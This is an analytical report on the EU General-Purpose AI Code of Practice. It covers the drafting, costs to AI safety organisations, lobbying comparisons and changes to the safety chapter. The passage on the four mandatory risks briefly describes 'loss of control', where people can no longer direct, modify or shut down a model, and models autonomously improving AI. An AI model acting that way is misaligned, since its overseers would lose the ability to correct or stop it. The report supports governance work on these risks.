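# What AI safety organisations gained from working on the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and what it cost them

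## The code, its authors and what counts as a return

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how AI companies can show they comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Ten of its twelve commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter ("the safety chapter"), which applies only to the most advanced of these models.

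Nonprofits, researchers and funders worried about catastrophic risk from AI put staff and money into drafting the code. Whether they got a good return is disputed, and most of the people who have published an assessment took part themselves. This section explains the code's legal status, who wrote it, and what could count as a return.

### What the law requires and what it left open

The AI Act puts duties on providers, the companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Farrell and Emborg (2025), who work at the nonprofits Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, list these duties. Article 53 requires nearly all providers to supply technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model and a summary of the training data, and to have a policy for respecting copyright. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must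 also run state-of-the-art evaluations, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses such large-scale risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can designate other models. Farrell and Emborg estimate that 5 to 15 companies worldwide provide models in this group.

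These duties are broad. One is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the Official Journal text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). A company lawyer cannot tell from that wording which risks count, how thoroughly to test for them, or how much remaining risk is too much. Article 56 left those details to codes of practice.

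Part of the reason was political. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them in a hurry after ChatGPT came out. Neither the Council nor the Parliament proposed a code. The idea seems to come from an informal paper of November 2023, in which France, Germany and Italy resisted binding new norms for these models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Codes of practice then appeared in the closing negotiations, which left no public record.

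The other reason was time. EU product law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write by consensus. This often takes up to three years, as Farrell and Emborg note, but the duties on general-purpose models began to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force. The code was a stopgap until a standard could replace it, and in August 2025 the Commission had not yet drafted a request for one.

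Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no code was finished in time, or if the AI Office (the Commission department that ran the drafting and enforces these rules) found the code inadequate. Without the advocates' work, the likely result was therefore a different code or a set of Commission rules. The value of their work is the difference between that result and the code that exists.

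### What a signature buys

Signing the code simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and will trust them more. It may also treat signing as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. For the first year, before fines became possible in August 2026, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

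A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance in another way. The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with those in the code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The code therefore has some influence on companies that never signed it, though less than a commitment would, and counting signatories understates its reach.

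Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, which myctrl.tools reproduces as *Article 55.2*, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that the article attaches only to European standards, under which a company that follows a harmonised standard counts as compliant on the points the standard covers unless an authority shows otherwise. The law firm Metaverse Law points out that the code itself contains a warning that adherence does not necessarily constitute evidence of compliance. Some commentators wrongly describe the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity. The legal information service Lexis+ did so in a note on the first draft, as did an earlier version of Farrell and Emborg's guide on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*.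 The guide had dropped the phrase by August 2025.

Signing the code protects a company less than a presumption of conformity would. For anyone who wants safer models, the drawback is that companies have less reason to sign. The benefit is that a company that signs and then does the bare minimum cannot use the code as a defence, because the Commission can still examine the facts of the case.

For the code to have effect, companies had to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to find it adequate, which they did at the start of August 2025. In practice, companies can sign chapters separately. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone, so xAI has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

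The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. Farrell and Emborg called the legal effect of this unclear; on one reading, every provider would have had to measure itself against the code, whether or not it had signed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph. Under the new version, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and the sentence about general validity is gone. Advocates who hoped in 2024 that a voluntary code would later apply to every provider can no longer count on that route.

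### How the text came about

The AI Office opened a call for participants and a public consultation on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. Four groups worked on it. The first handled transparency and copyright, which concern all providers. The other three dealt only with models with systemic risk. One covered identifying and assessing risks, one covered technical measures against them, and one covered risk management inside the company. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (all called "chairs" from here on) led the groups, four in the first and three in each of the others, so nine people were responsible for what became the safety chapter.

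They published three drafts and then the final text, more than two months late. Each draft went out for comment:

| Stage | Date | Written responses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 30 July to 18 September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |
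| Final text | 10 July 2025 | none: drafting closed |

The counts come from a researcher's request for documents, public on the site AsktheEU, and the European Commission gives the same number for the first draft. They are incomplete. They add up to 998 responses to the three drafts, but the AI Office reported more than 1,600 in its closing message to participants, which the picture-industry association CEPIC posted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The missing 600 or so presumably went in on forms for the other working groups. One organisation could fill in several forms per draft, so there were far fewer respondents than responses. The AI Office also reported 18 working-group meetings and plenaries, and the Commission's own summary adds 40 workshops.

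Both of the forms that appear in two rounds drew fewer responses the second time. Commenting on three long drafts in less than five months takes a lot of work, and some participants evidently gave up or had said what they wanted to say. An organisation with paid staff assigned to the code could keep going, and its comments would have made up a larger share of the total as others dropped out. This is some evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether the chairs listened.

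Official sources give different numbers of participants. In September 2024, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) counted nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening meeting. The Commission's March 2025 description of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, identifies these as the eligible respondents to the summer call. On publication day, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credited "over 1,000 stakeholders", while the AI Office thanked more than 1,400.

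These figures can all be true. The first is the pool at the start. The last looks like a running total for the whole process, including people who joined later and the member-state officials whom the Commission names among its 1,400, but this is an inference because the Commission gives no breakdown. "Over 1,000" fits either count and is probably just a loose phrase. None of the figures measures activity, because someone who logged in once to the opening meeting counts as much as someone who commented on every draft.

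### Chairs, participants and advocates

Accounts of who "worked on the code" tend to merge three roles that carried very different amounts of power.

The chairs wrote the text. The AI Office picked them for expertise and independence and did not pay them, though a consortium of consultancies supported their work. They did not have to reach consensus, so they could adopt a measure that most participants disliked. Their freedom was still limited, because the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout and the code would have had little effect if the big providers had refused to sign it or the Commission had found it inadequate. Some of the chairs held posts at organisations in the AI safety field, but they sat as individuals. The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's consent, so the people who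 know best why the wording changed mostly cannot explain it.

Working-group participants, who commented on the code, applied through a public call. The AI Office checked their eligibility; a civil society organisation, for example, needed a presence in the EU. Each organisation could have one representative in each group. Participants could attend meetings, answer the chairs' polls, speak if given a turn, and send written comments within about two weeks of a meeting. Providers, as the companies that would have to follow the code, also met the chairs in dedicated workshops for each round. Farrell and Emborg mention a separate workshop for civil society too, and any participant could ask a chair for a private meeting.

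Outside advocates did not need a place in the drafting process. They met Commission officials, members of the European Parliament and national governments, wrote open letters and briefed journalists. This work could influence decisions that drafting comments could not, such as whether the Commission kept its position when companies or foreign governments objected. It could also continue after the code was published on 10 July 2025.

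One organisation could fill all three roles, with one employee as a chair, another in a working group and a third in a minister's office. The counterfactual differs for each role. For a chair, it depends on who would otherwise have had the post and what that person would have written. For a participant, it depends on whether another of the hundreds of commenters made the same point. For an advocate, it depends on whether officials would have given way without the pressure. An organisation that claims credit for "shaping the code" should say which role it means.

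"Safety organisations" here means nonprofits and research groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. Digital-rights groups, by contrast, work mainly on privacy, discrimination, surveillance and free expression. Both usually count as civil society in Brussels, and they can be allies, for instance against a general weakening of the Act. But they wanted different things from the list of risks that providers must assess, so one could gain without the other benefiting. Official statistics do not help to distinguish them. The Commission mentioned "AI safety experts" alongside civil society organisations in its July 2025 press release, but gave no numbers.

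### Return as a chain

The safety organisations spent money and staff time on the code because they wanted fewer catastrophes. That work was meant to shape the code's text, the text to change company conduct, and the change in conduct to lower risk. The return is therefore the reduction in risk, rather than the text itself, compared with what would have happened anyway and set against the other uses that the same people and money could have had.

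Suppose a think tank employee works for a year on a sentence that obliges signatories to let outside testers examine a model before release. The chairs adopt it word for word. A provider signs, finds the testing inconvenient, and withdraws its signature, which the Commission's rules allow at any time. It then offers its in-house tests as an alternative means of compliance, and the AI Office, short of staff, accepts them. The think tank got all the wording it asked for, but no outsider has tested the model. The sentence would also have made little difference if the provider had already planned to hire outside testers, because the testing would have happened without it.

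An effort succeeds only if all three links hold. If each independently had even odds of holding, one effort in eight would succeed. In practice, links can hold partially, and they are not independent, since an organisation that helps to write a measure may later help the AI Office to check it. Still, the arithmetic shows why success at the first link, the easiest to point to, is poor evidence of success at the last. There is also less direct evidence for each successive link. Anyone can read the text, but conduct is only partly visible, and nobody can observe the effect on the risk of a rare catastrophe. The case for the last link therefore has to rest on argument about what the conduct would prevent.

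How a decision turned out is not a reliable guide to whether it was sound on the evidence available at the time. In autumn 2024, an organisation choosing whether to assign people to work on the code knew that the Act was in force, that the duties had a fixed starting date, that no standard was coming soon, and that the AI Office was inviting comments from nearly anyone with a plausible interest. It also knew that the code would be voluntary and that the AI Office was less than a year old. It did not know that from January 2025, when two of the three drafts were already out, the US federal government would turn against AI safety rules and against foreign regulation of American AI companies.

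That turn is therefore a poor reason to call the original decision a mistake. It is fair to consider it when judging later decisions, such as whether to keep the same staff in Brussels in spring 2025 or hire more, because by then everyone could see it.

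## What the organisations and funders put in

Safety organisations were placing people in Brussels well before work on the code began. Some of the staff who commented on the drafts already had jobs there and would have been paid the same salaries without the code, so their salaries were not an added cost of working on it.

### The case for Brussels

*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a post from early 2022 about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), is an early statement of the case. Its author expected the EU to spread its approach to AI abroad through standards, trade agreements and research norms. People with influence in EU policy could help spread the approach if it turned out to be sound, and correct it or hold it back if it did not. Researchers had not yet agreed on what was sound, but people already in influential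 positions could use their judgement when the time came.

This argument supports sending people to Brussels whether EU policy is good or bad, so it gives no basis for deciding how many to send or what result would count as failure.

The organisers of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a training programme for graduates, were more practical in *Opportunities for impact beyond the EU AI Act*, written in autumn 2023 as negotiations on the Act were closing. They expected the bodies that enforce the Act to be short of money and skilled staff, so they thought a few well-prepared people could make a big difference. They also suggested working on technical standards, persuading other countries to copy good European rules, and lobbying for safety research in the next EU budget. They had an interest in recommending this work because they were recruiting for their own programme, which paid for placements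 of four to six months at think tanks such as The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

In February 2024, the anonymous post *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy (Feb 24)* (2024) called the AI Office the largest opportunity overall. The Office planned to hire 100 people, about 80 of them from outside the Commission department it belongs to. The post said the Office might struggle to find good people because it paid around $3,000 a month after tax, which was low by the standards of tech companies. It also said early decisions would probably be hard to reverse. The post mentioned codes of practice only in passing, as one of the Office's tasks.

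Both posts were mainly about staffing the regulator, the standards bodies and the think tanks around them. The field already wanted people in Brussels for those roles, and they worked on the code later. Their salaries therefore overstate what the field gave up to work on the code, but it did give something up, because the same people could have spent the year on standards or enforcement.

The obvious objection was that EU rules would not change what developers do elsewhere. To test it, one advocate who had put a lot of time into the AI Act wrote out the argument. It said that there was little evidence that European digital rules other than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, mattered much outside Europe, and that the EU's claims of global reach could be self-serving. The advocate thought the effort could fail if the rules were so strict that companies left the market, if they did not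 spread, or if they were empty, like the cookie banners that people click away. The advocate considered empty rules by far the most likely of these, and saw no reason yet to expect the Commission's promotion of its rules abroad to fail.

If empty rules were the main danger, organisations had good reason to work on the code in particular, because its drafters had to specify what companies must do. The advocate's other two worries give less reason to work on it, since better drafting cannot make a foreign government copy the text.

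People in the field also disagreed about method. Some thought the field put too much effort into policy research and too little into open letters, press work and campaigning. They partly blamed Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that it was far from clear that effort should have moved from research or work in Brussels to public communication. The employee's personal impression, which concerns the negotiations on the Act rather than the code, was that the two approaches had helped each other. The employee thought the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development had prompted discussion that made The Future Society's conversations with policymakers more productive.

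While the chairs were drafting, *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* asked AI safety researchers worldwide to respond to an AI Office consultation on how to interpret the rules, including how to estimate the computing power used in training. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already expressed willingness to sign the code. A commenter from a safety organisation knew of no public statement to that effect, and thought it would be easier to argue that AI safety was over-represented in the EU than under-represented. Many safety organisations had supported the code, and nearly all the chairs were respected governance researchers. If the commenter was right about representation, one more person commenting on drafts in spring 2025 would have added little, though the group as a whole may have added a lot.

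### Who took part

Staff and budget figures are available for only some of the organisations. The Future Society's figures come from its entry in the EU Transparency Register, the official list of lobbyists. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* reproduces the entry as it stood in September 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* and the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) give each organisation's spending. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has a funding page on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly. The only sources for ALLAI and Partnership on AI are their own accounts of taking part, ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

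| Organisation | Known part in the code | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Lists the code among its standards and governance work | – | Plans for its next $300,000; room for more than €2 million |
| The Future Society | Lists the consultation and working groups among its EU files | 2 full-time equivalents on all EU AI governance (2023) | €1,990,992 in total (2023) |
| Pour Demain | Employee co-wrote a guide to codes of practice and commented on the process | – | – |
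| Future of Life Institute | Employee co-wrote the same guide | 22 listed, one with "EU" in the job title | $17.4 million in total, $5.3 million of it on policy (2024) |
| Centre for Future Generations | None mentioned in its annual report | 35 full-time equivalents (2025) | €7,282,136 in total (2025) |
| ALLAI | Answered consultations; its expert Catelijne Muller presented to working groups | – | – |
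| Partnership on AI | One of nearly 1,000 stakeholders | – | – |

A dash means no figure is established. ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, and Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes AI companies, are not safety organisations in the narrow sense, though ALLAI did work on the safety chapter. Each organisation describes its own role here and has a reason to sound involved.

### Why whole budgets mislead

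The code cost far less than the roughly €25 million that the three annual totals in the table add up to.

The clearest case is the Centre for Future Generations, which spent its €7.28 million on four programmes (advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions), an incubator for new projects, and overheads. Its AI team put most of its public effort in 2025 into a "CERN for AI", a proposed European research institution modelled on the physics laboratory. The team also built a tracker of how the EU enforces its digital laws, including the AI Act. The organisation's annual report does not mention the code. Some staff may have commented on a draft, but nothing published justifies counting all 35 people, or even the whole AI team, as having worked on the code. The headcount also depends on the legal entity. Companyweb's *Information about CFG* gives 10.9 full-time equivalents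 for the Belgian entity in 2024, but the organisation also has a Dutch foundation.

Nearly half of the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2024 went on grantmaking. Its policy budget of $5.3 million covered work worldwide, including campaigns for a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its main products for Brussels were an online tool for reading the AI Act and a newsletter about it. Both would have helped people following the code, but neither was work on the text. The institute also gave The Future Society €365,000 in 2023, so adding the two organisations' budgets counts that money twice.

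The Future Society's register entry is the most useful record because it separates EU work from everything else. Four people spent the equivalent of two full-time jobs on EU AI governance: one at 75%, two at 50% and one at 25%. This work was not limited to the code, as the entry also lists the AI Act and a proposed directive on AI liability. The entry's financial year, 2023, also ended before drafting of the code began. Five donors gave about €1.92 million of the nearly €2 million budget. DALHAP Investments gave the most, €750,000. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000, but it manages funds for many donors, so its name does not show whose money this was.

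Budgets can also understate what an organisation put in. SaferAI's executive director, Siméon Campos, took no salary and lived on other grants, so his time would not have appeared in the organisation's wage bill. With its next $300,000, SaferAI wanted to put him on the payroll, hire machine-learning researchers and research assistants, and make more use of part-time senior staff. None of these plans was specific to the code. SaferAI was also rating AI companies' risk management and taking part in American and international work on AI standards.

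One donor on the site, Adam Gleave, put most of his remaining budget of about $125,000 into SaferAI. He warned that its leaders were inexperienced and that running so many different projects would strain them. He said he had not searched widely for alternatives and claimed only that SaferAI cleared his general bar for funding, not that it was the best use of an extra dollar. According to an assessment on the same page, many of SaferAI's initiatives could well fail even if it did everything right, partly because AI companies were lobbying against safety standards.

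SaferAI's grant was for general support as well as hiring, and the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grants include several for general support. Recipients can spend general support on whatever they choose, so even a complete list of grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor to AI safety, would not show how much was spent on the code. Any cost estimate therefore has to start from the time people spent on it.

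### An estimate of the cost

The estimate below is original to this report and covers work on the code by people concerned with catastrophic risk, from the opening of the consultation in July 2024 to the code's publication in July 2025. It leaves out earlier lobbying on the Act, anything after publication, the fellowship placements, and the costs to the AI Office and companies.

| | Low | Middle | High |
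|---|---|---|---|
| Core organisations | 4, with half a post each: 2 years | 7, with one post each: 7 years | 10, with one and a half posts each: 15 years |
| Occasional participants | 12 organisations, half a month each: 0.5 years | 24, one month each: 2 years | 36, one and a half months each: 4.5 years |
| Nine chairs of the safety chapter, unpaid | One day a week: 1.5 years | Two days a week: 3 years | Three days a week: 4.5 years |
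| Other unpaid experts | 24 people, one week each: 0.5 years | 48 people, two weeks each: 2 years | 96 people, three weeks each: 6 years |
| **Full-time years** | **4.5** | **14** | **30** |
| Cost of a full-time year | €110,000 | €150,000 | €210,000 |
| **Total cost** | **€0.5 million** | **€2.1 million** | **€6.3 million** |
| Paid staff only | €0.3 million | €1.35 million | €4.1 million |

The low case counts SaferAI, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute as core organisations. The other cases add groups whose time on the code is unknown, possibly including the research organisations METR, RAND and GovAI. The staffing assumption is based on The Future Society's two full-time equivalents for all EU work on AI. Half a post would be a quarter of that, and one and a half posts would be three quarters. A group of this kind could hardly have put more than one and a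 half posts into the code without dropping its other EU work.

An occasional participant who spent two days on the consultation, two on each of the three drafts and two in meetings would have used ten working days, or about half a month. This is the low figure, and an organisation that consulted colleagues or met the chairs privately would have needed longer.

*Chairs.* AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and the AI researcher Matthias Samwald as the safety chapter's lead authors. Six vice-chairs worked with them. The estimate assumes ten months of work, from the opening plenary to publication, and the number of days a week is a guess. One day a week seems very little for people who wrote three drafts and a final text while reading hundreds of comments, so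 the middle figure may be too low.

*Other unpaid experts* are academics and independent researchers who answered consultations or advised a participant. The numbers for this group are guesses and are the least reliable in the table.

*Cost of a year.* The Centre for Future Generations spent about €111,000 on personnel for each full-time equivalent in 2025, or about €208,000 including all its other spending. The low and high cases use these two figures, rounded, and the middle case lies between them. A year of work at a small group with junior staff would cost less. The same rates apply to unpaid time, although several of the chairs could have earned much more elsewhere.

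The high total is nearly thirteen times the low one, and the core organisations account for about half of the total time in the middle and high cases. If those seven organisations had published timesheets, most of the uncertainty would disappear.

It is debatable whether to count the chairs' time, since not all of them came from the AI safety field. Excluding their time lowers the middle estimate from 14 years to 11, and from €2.1 million to €1.65 million. But leaving out all unpaid time would understate the code's cost. An academic who spends two days a week on an EU text is not doing research on those days, and a university usually pays for them.

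Even the middle figure is small compared with what the field spends. The Future of Life Institute alone spent more than twice as much on policy in 2024. Work on the code probably strained the field's staff more than its budgets. Few people can read a draft on testing AI models and send back usable legal wording within two weeks. Fourteen full-time years of their work is a lot for a field whose Brussels teams could be as small as two posts, judging by The Future Society.

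### Industry and rights groups

Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. The same groups put the total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The increase of €38 million since 2023 is about 18 times the middle estimate for the code.

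The gap in people is just as wide. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 890 full-time lobbyists on tech policy, up from 699 in 2023. Of the 890, 437 have passes to the European Parliament. The middle estimate of 14 full-time years is less than 2% of what 890 full-time lobbyists work in a year.

These comparisons exaggerate the imbalance on the code itself, because the €151 million covers lobbying on every digital law, including those on online platforms, competition and data. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), drawing on the same research, reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025. But AI lobbying also covers far more than one voluntary code. If companies spent 1.4% of their lobbying money on the code, they matched the middle estimate. A tenth would be about €15 million, seven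 times as much. The share seems likely to fall between those two, which would mean that industry outspent the safety organisations, but by much less than the totals suggest.

Comparing register entries can't settle this either. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database built on the register, warns that companies declare what they spend on lobbying the EU, while nonprofits declare their whole budget worldwide. The Future Society's €2 million covers all its work, so it can't be compared directly with the €10 million Meta declared for EU lobbying alone.

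In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the drafting, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. This was true when counting organisations instead of money, since the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. But most of the 400 were not safety organisations, and the model developers had their own workshops with the chairs.

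For digital-rights groups, the nearest comparison is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundation money for public-interest work on AI. *Our impact in 2024* reports that the fund secured more than €5 million in new funding that year. This is money raised, possibly for several years, not grants paid out. In 2025 the fund had 17 funders and supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of the organisations work on social and environmental justice, and their projects range from lawsuits to guides for policymakers.

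The fund therefore raised more than twice the middle estimate for the code, but that money was for a much wider range of work. Split evenly among 60 organisations, €5 million is about €83,000 each, which would pay for less than one year of full-time work at the lowest rate in the estimate. A rights group with that much money and several laws to follow would have found it hard to keep someone working on the code through three drafts.

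## What the safety chapter gained and lost

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to identify the risks of its most advanced models, estimate how large each one is and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The safety framework records the company's general rules for doing this, and the model report shows how it applied them to one model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final text of July 2025, sets out this process, but much of it was already in the Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The biggest change in the eight months between them was in how much the companies could decide for themselves.

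The companies were already doing some of what they promised, so the gain has to be measured against their practice in mid-2025. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) compares each measure in the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety frameworks and model cards (the reports that companies publish with new models). For most measures, it cites relevant passages from at least five companies. It does not judge whether anyone complied, and a passage in a policy does not prove that staff follow it. Nor does it cover the changes the chairs made after the third draft.

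Two people who worked on the code saw a bigger gap between the text and company practice. Henry Papadatos commented on the drafts and wrote the analysis in AI Frontiers. SaferAI's director, Campos (2025), went through the final text commitment by commitment in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk to AI safety researchers. Their views are not independent, since Papadatos thanks both Campos and Stelling for comments on his article.

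Their view is compatible with Stelling's count, because the five companies may be different each time. Campos complained that companies had been "cherry picking" practices, so that none was ahead of the others on everything. If he is right, the chapter's main contribution was to apply the whole set of practices to every signatory.

The table compares the first and final texts with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs' notes to that draft record the main changes from the second draft.

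| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Six listed | A fixed list, plus others that are reasonably foreseeable | Four, plus any others that a set process turns up |
| Risk modelling | Analysis of the pathways to harm | Scenarios required, formal modelling optional | Formal modelling required |
| Risk estimates | Probability of harm | In numbers where possible | In numbers or words |
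| Risk tiers | At least one intolerable without safeguards | At least one unacceptable | At least one that the model has not reached |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" expert testing | Required unless the model is deemed safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Security | In proportion to the risk | At least level SL3 on RAND's scale | A goal set by the company, with a minimum list of attackers |
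| Full report to the AI Office | Before the decision it supports | One for each model released | By release, or up to 15 working days later |
| Publication | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay, near misses included | Report without undue delay | Report within 2 to 15 days |
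| Whistleblowers | Channels and protections | A ban on retaliation | A ban on retaliation, as an example of good culture |

### Four risks for everyone

Every signatory must assess four risks. The first is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of whole populations or senior decision-makers, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

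In July 2025, according to Papadatos, no company's framework fully covered all four risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation and only partly covered cyberattacks, while Meta's left out loss of control. Campos thought that Google DeepMind might be the only company covering all the usual risks, but wasn't sure.

The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final text covers automated research under loss of control, which includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Discrimination is now one of the examples, along with privacy and freedom of expression, that a company must consider when it looks for risks beyond the four. The company has to manage such a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, and one condition is that the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much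 weaker models can also discriminate, so a company can easily argue that discrimination doesn't qualify. The code kept the risks that safety organisations cared about but made those that rights groups cared about optional in practice.

### Modelling and estimating the risk

Risk modelling means spelling out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. For a biological attack, a company might describe an attacker with some laboratory training, work out where that person would normally get stuck, and choose tests that show whether the model helps at those points. Without this work, a test score is hard to interpret. A model that answers 70% of virology questions correctly could be dangerous or harmless, depending on whether the questions cover what the attacker lacks.

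In the third draft, companies had to develop at least one scenario for each risk, but the chairs noted that methods such as risk modelling were not mandatory. The final text makes modelling compulsory and requires it to be "at least state-of-the-art", so the safety organisations ended the last round with more than they had in March. The requirement also went well beyond what most companies did. According to Campos, only Meta's framework described the scenarios the company was worried about. Outsiders found it hard to judge whether the other companies had set their thresholds at the right level, because they didn't know what the thresholds were meant to prevent.

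The last round of drafting, however, weakened the requirement on risk estimation. Once it has modelled a risk, a company must estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The third draft required numbers where possible and appropriate, but the final text lets a company simply call a risk "moderate". Campos described the requirement as if it called for at least rough numbers, and gave the example of a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. The final text allows such an estimate but does not require one, and Campos himself thought that companies avoid publishing such figures because they look bad.

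Even estimating risk in words is new for most companies. Papadatos says they typically only compared test results with a capability threshold, which shows a regulator what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to be hurt.

### Tiers, and who decides what is acceptable

A risk tier is a measurable level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do. A company lists in its framework the safeguards it would need at each tier and forecasts when it will pass the highest tier it has reached so far. This should stop it from making up its standard when a finished model is waiting for release. The chairs' example in the third draft was a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. The chairs noted that the security a company would need before reaching that tier did not yet exist.

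A signatory may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for things like tests that understate what the model can do. This is stricter than the first draft, under which a company could have used a cost-benefit analysis to justify going ahead. Campos thought the stricter rule excluded a provision in Anthropic's framework that allowed temporary safeguards when the permanent ones were not ready. He also believed, but wasn't certain, that xAI's framework had no rule for stopping.

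The weakness is that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The second draft required risk tiers to follow a "fixed and comparable scale" across signatories. The chairs dropped this in the third draft because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define their own tiers. The third draft still required at least one tier of unacceptable risk, and criteria in line with internationally endorsed best practice or AI Office guidance where these existed. The final text contains neither requirement. A company must define one tier above its model's current level and justify where it sets the limit of acceptable risk.

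Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same tests on equally capable models, make opposite decisions, and both comply with the code, as long as the AI Office accepted their reasoning. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator itself sets the limit, at less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He accepts that nobody can yet set numerical limits like that for every AI risk.

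Companies can also change their tiers. They must settle the framework at least two weeks before a release, but they can change it later if they explain the change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five working days. The AI Office will therefore at least know if a company lowers its standard shortly before a launch.

### Outside testers and two ways round them

Before a release, both the company's own team and independent evaluators must test the model. The evaluators cannot depend on the company for money or management. The company has to give them adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with enough computing power and time. The final text says at least 20 working days is suitable for most tests. Any reports the evaluators produce go to the AI Office with the model report, as far as confidentiality allows.

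Evaluators also gain rights after a model is released. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version and to a version with fewer safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow basic rules on user data and public safety. It normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. Campos pointed out that companies had been able to stop working with testers who were too critical, so testers held back. He expected the chapter to reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

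One of the two ways a company can avoid outside testing before release is to look for qualified evaluators and fail to find any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that offers unattractive terms could fail to find evaluators and not mind much, although it has to justify the lack of outside testing in the model report.

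The other way is to show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. For example, a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together can skip most of the work on the smaller two once it has shown that the large one is safe. In the third draft, this option applied only to models derived directly from one that had already gone through the code's full process. The chairs warned in that draft that too broad a definition could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical comments.

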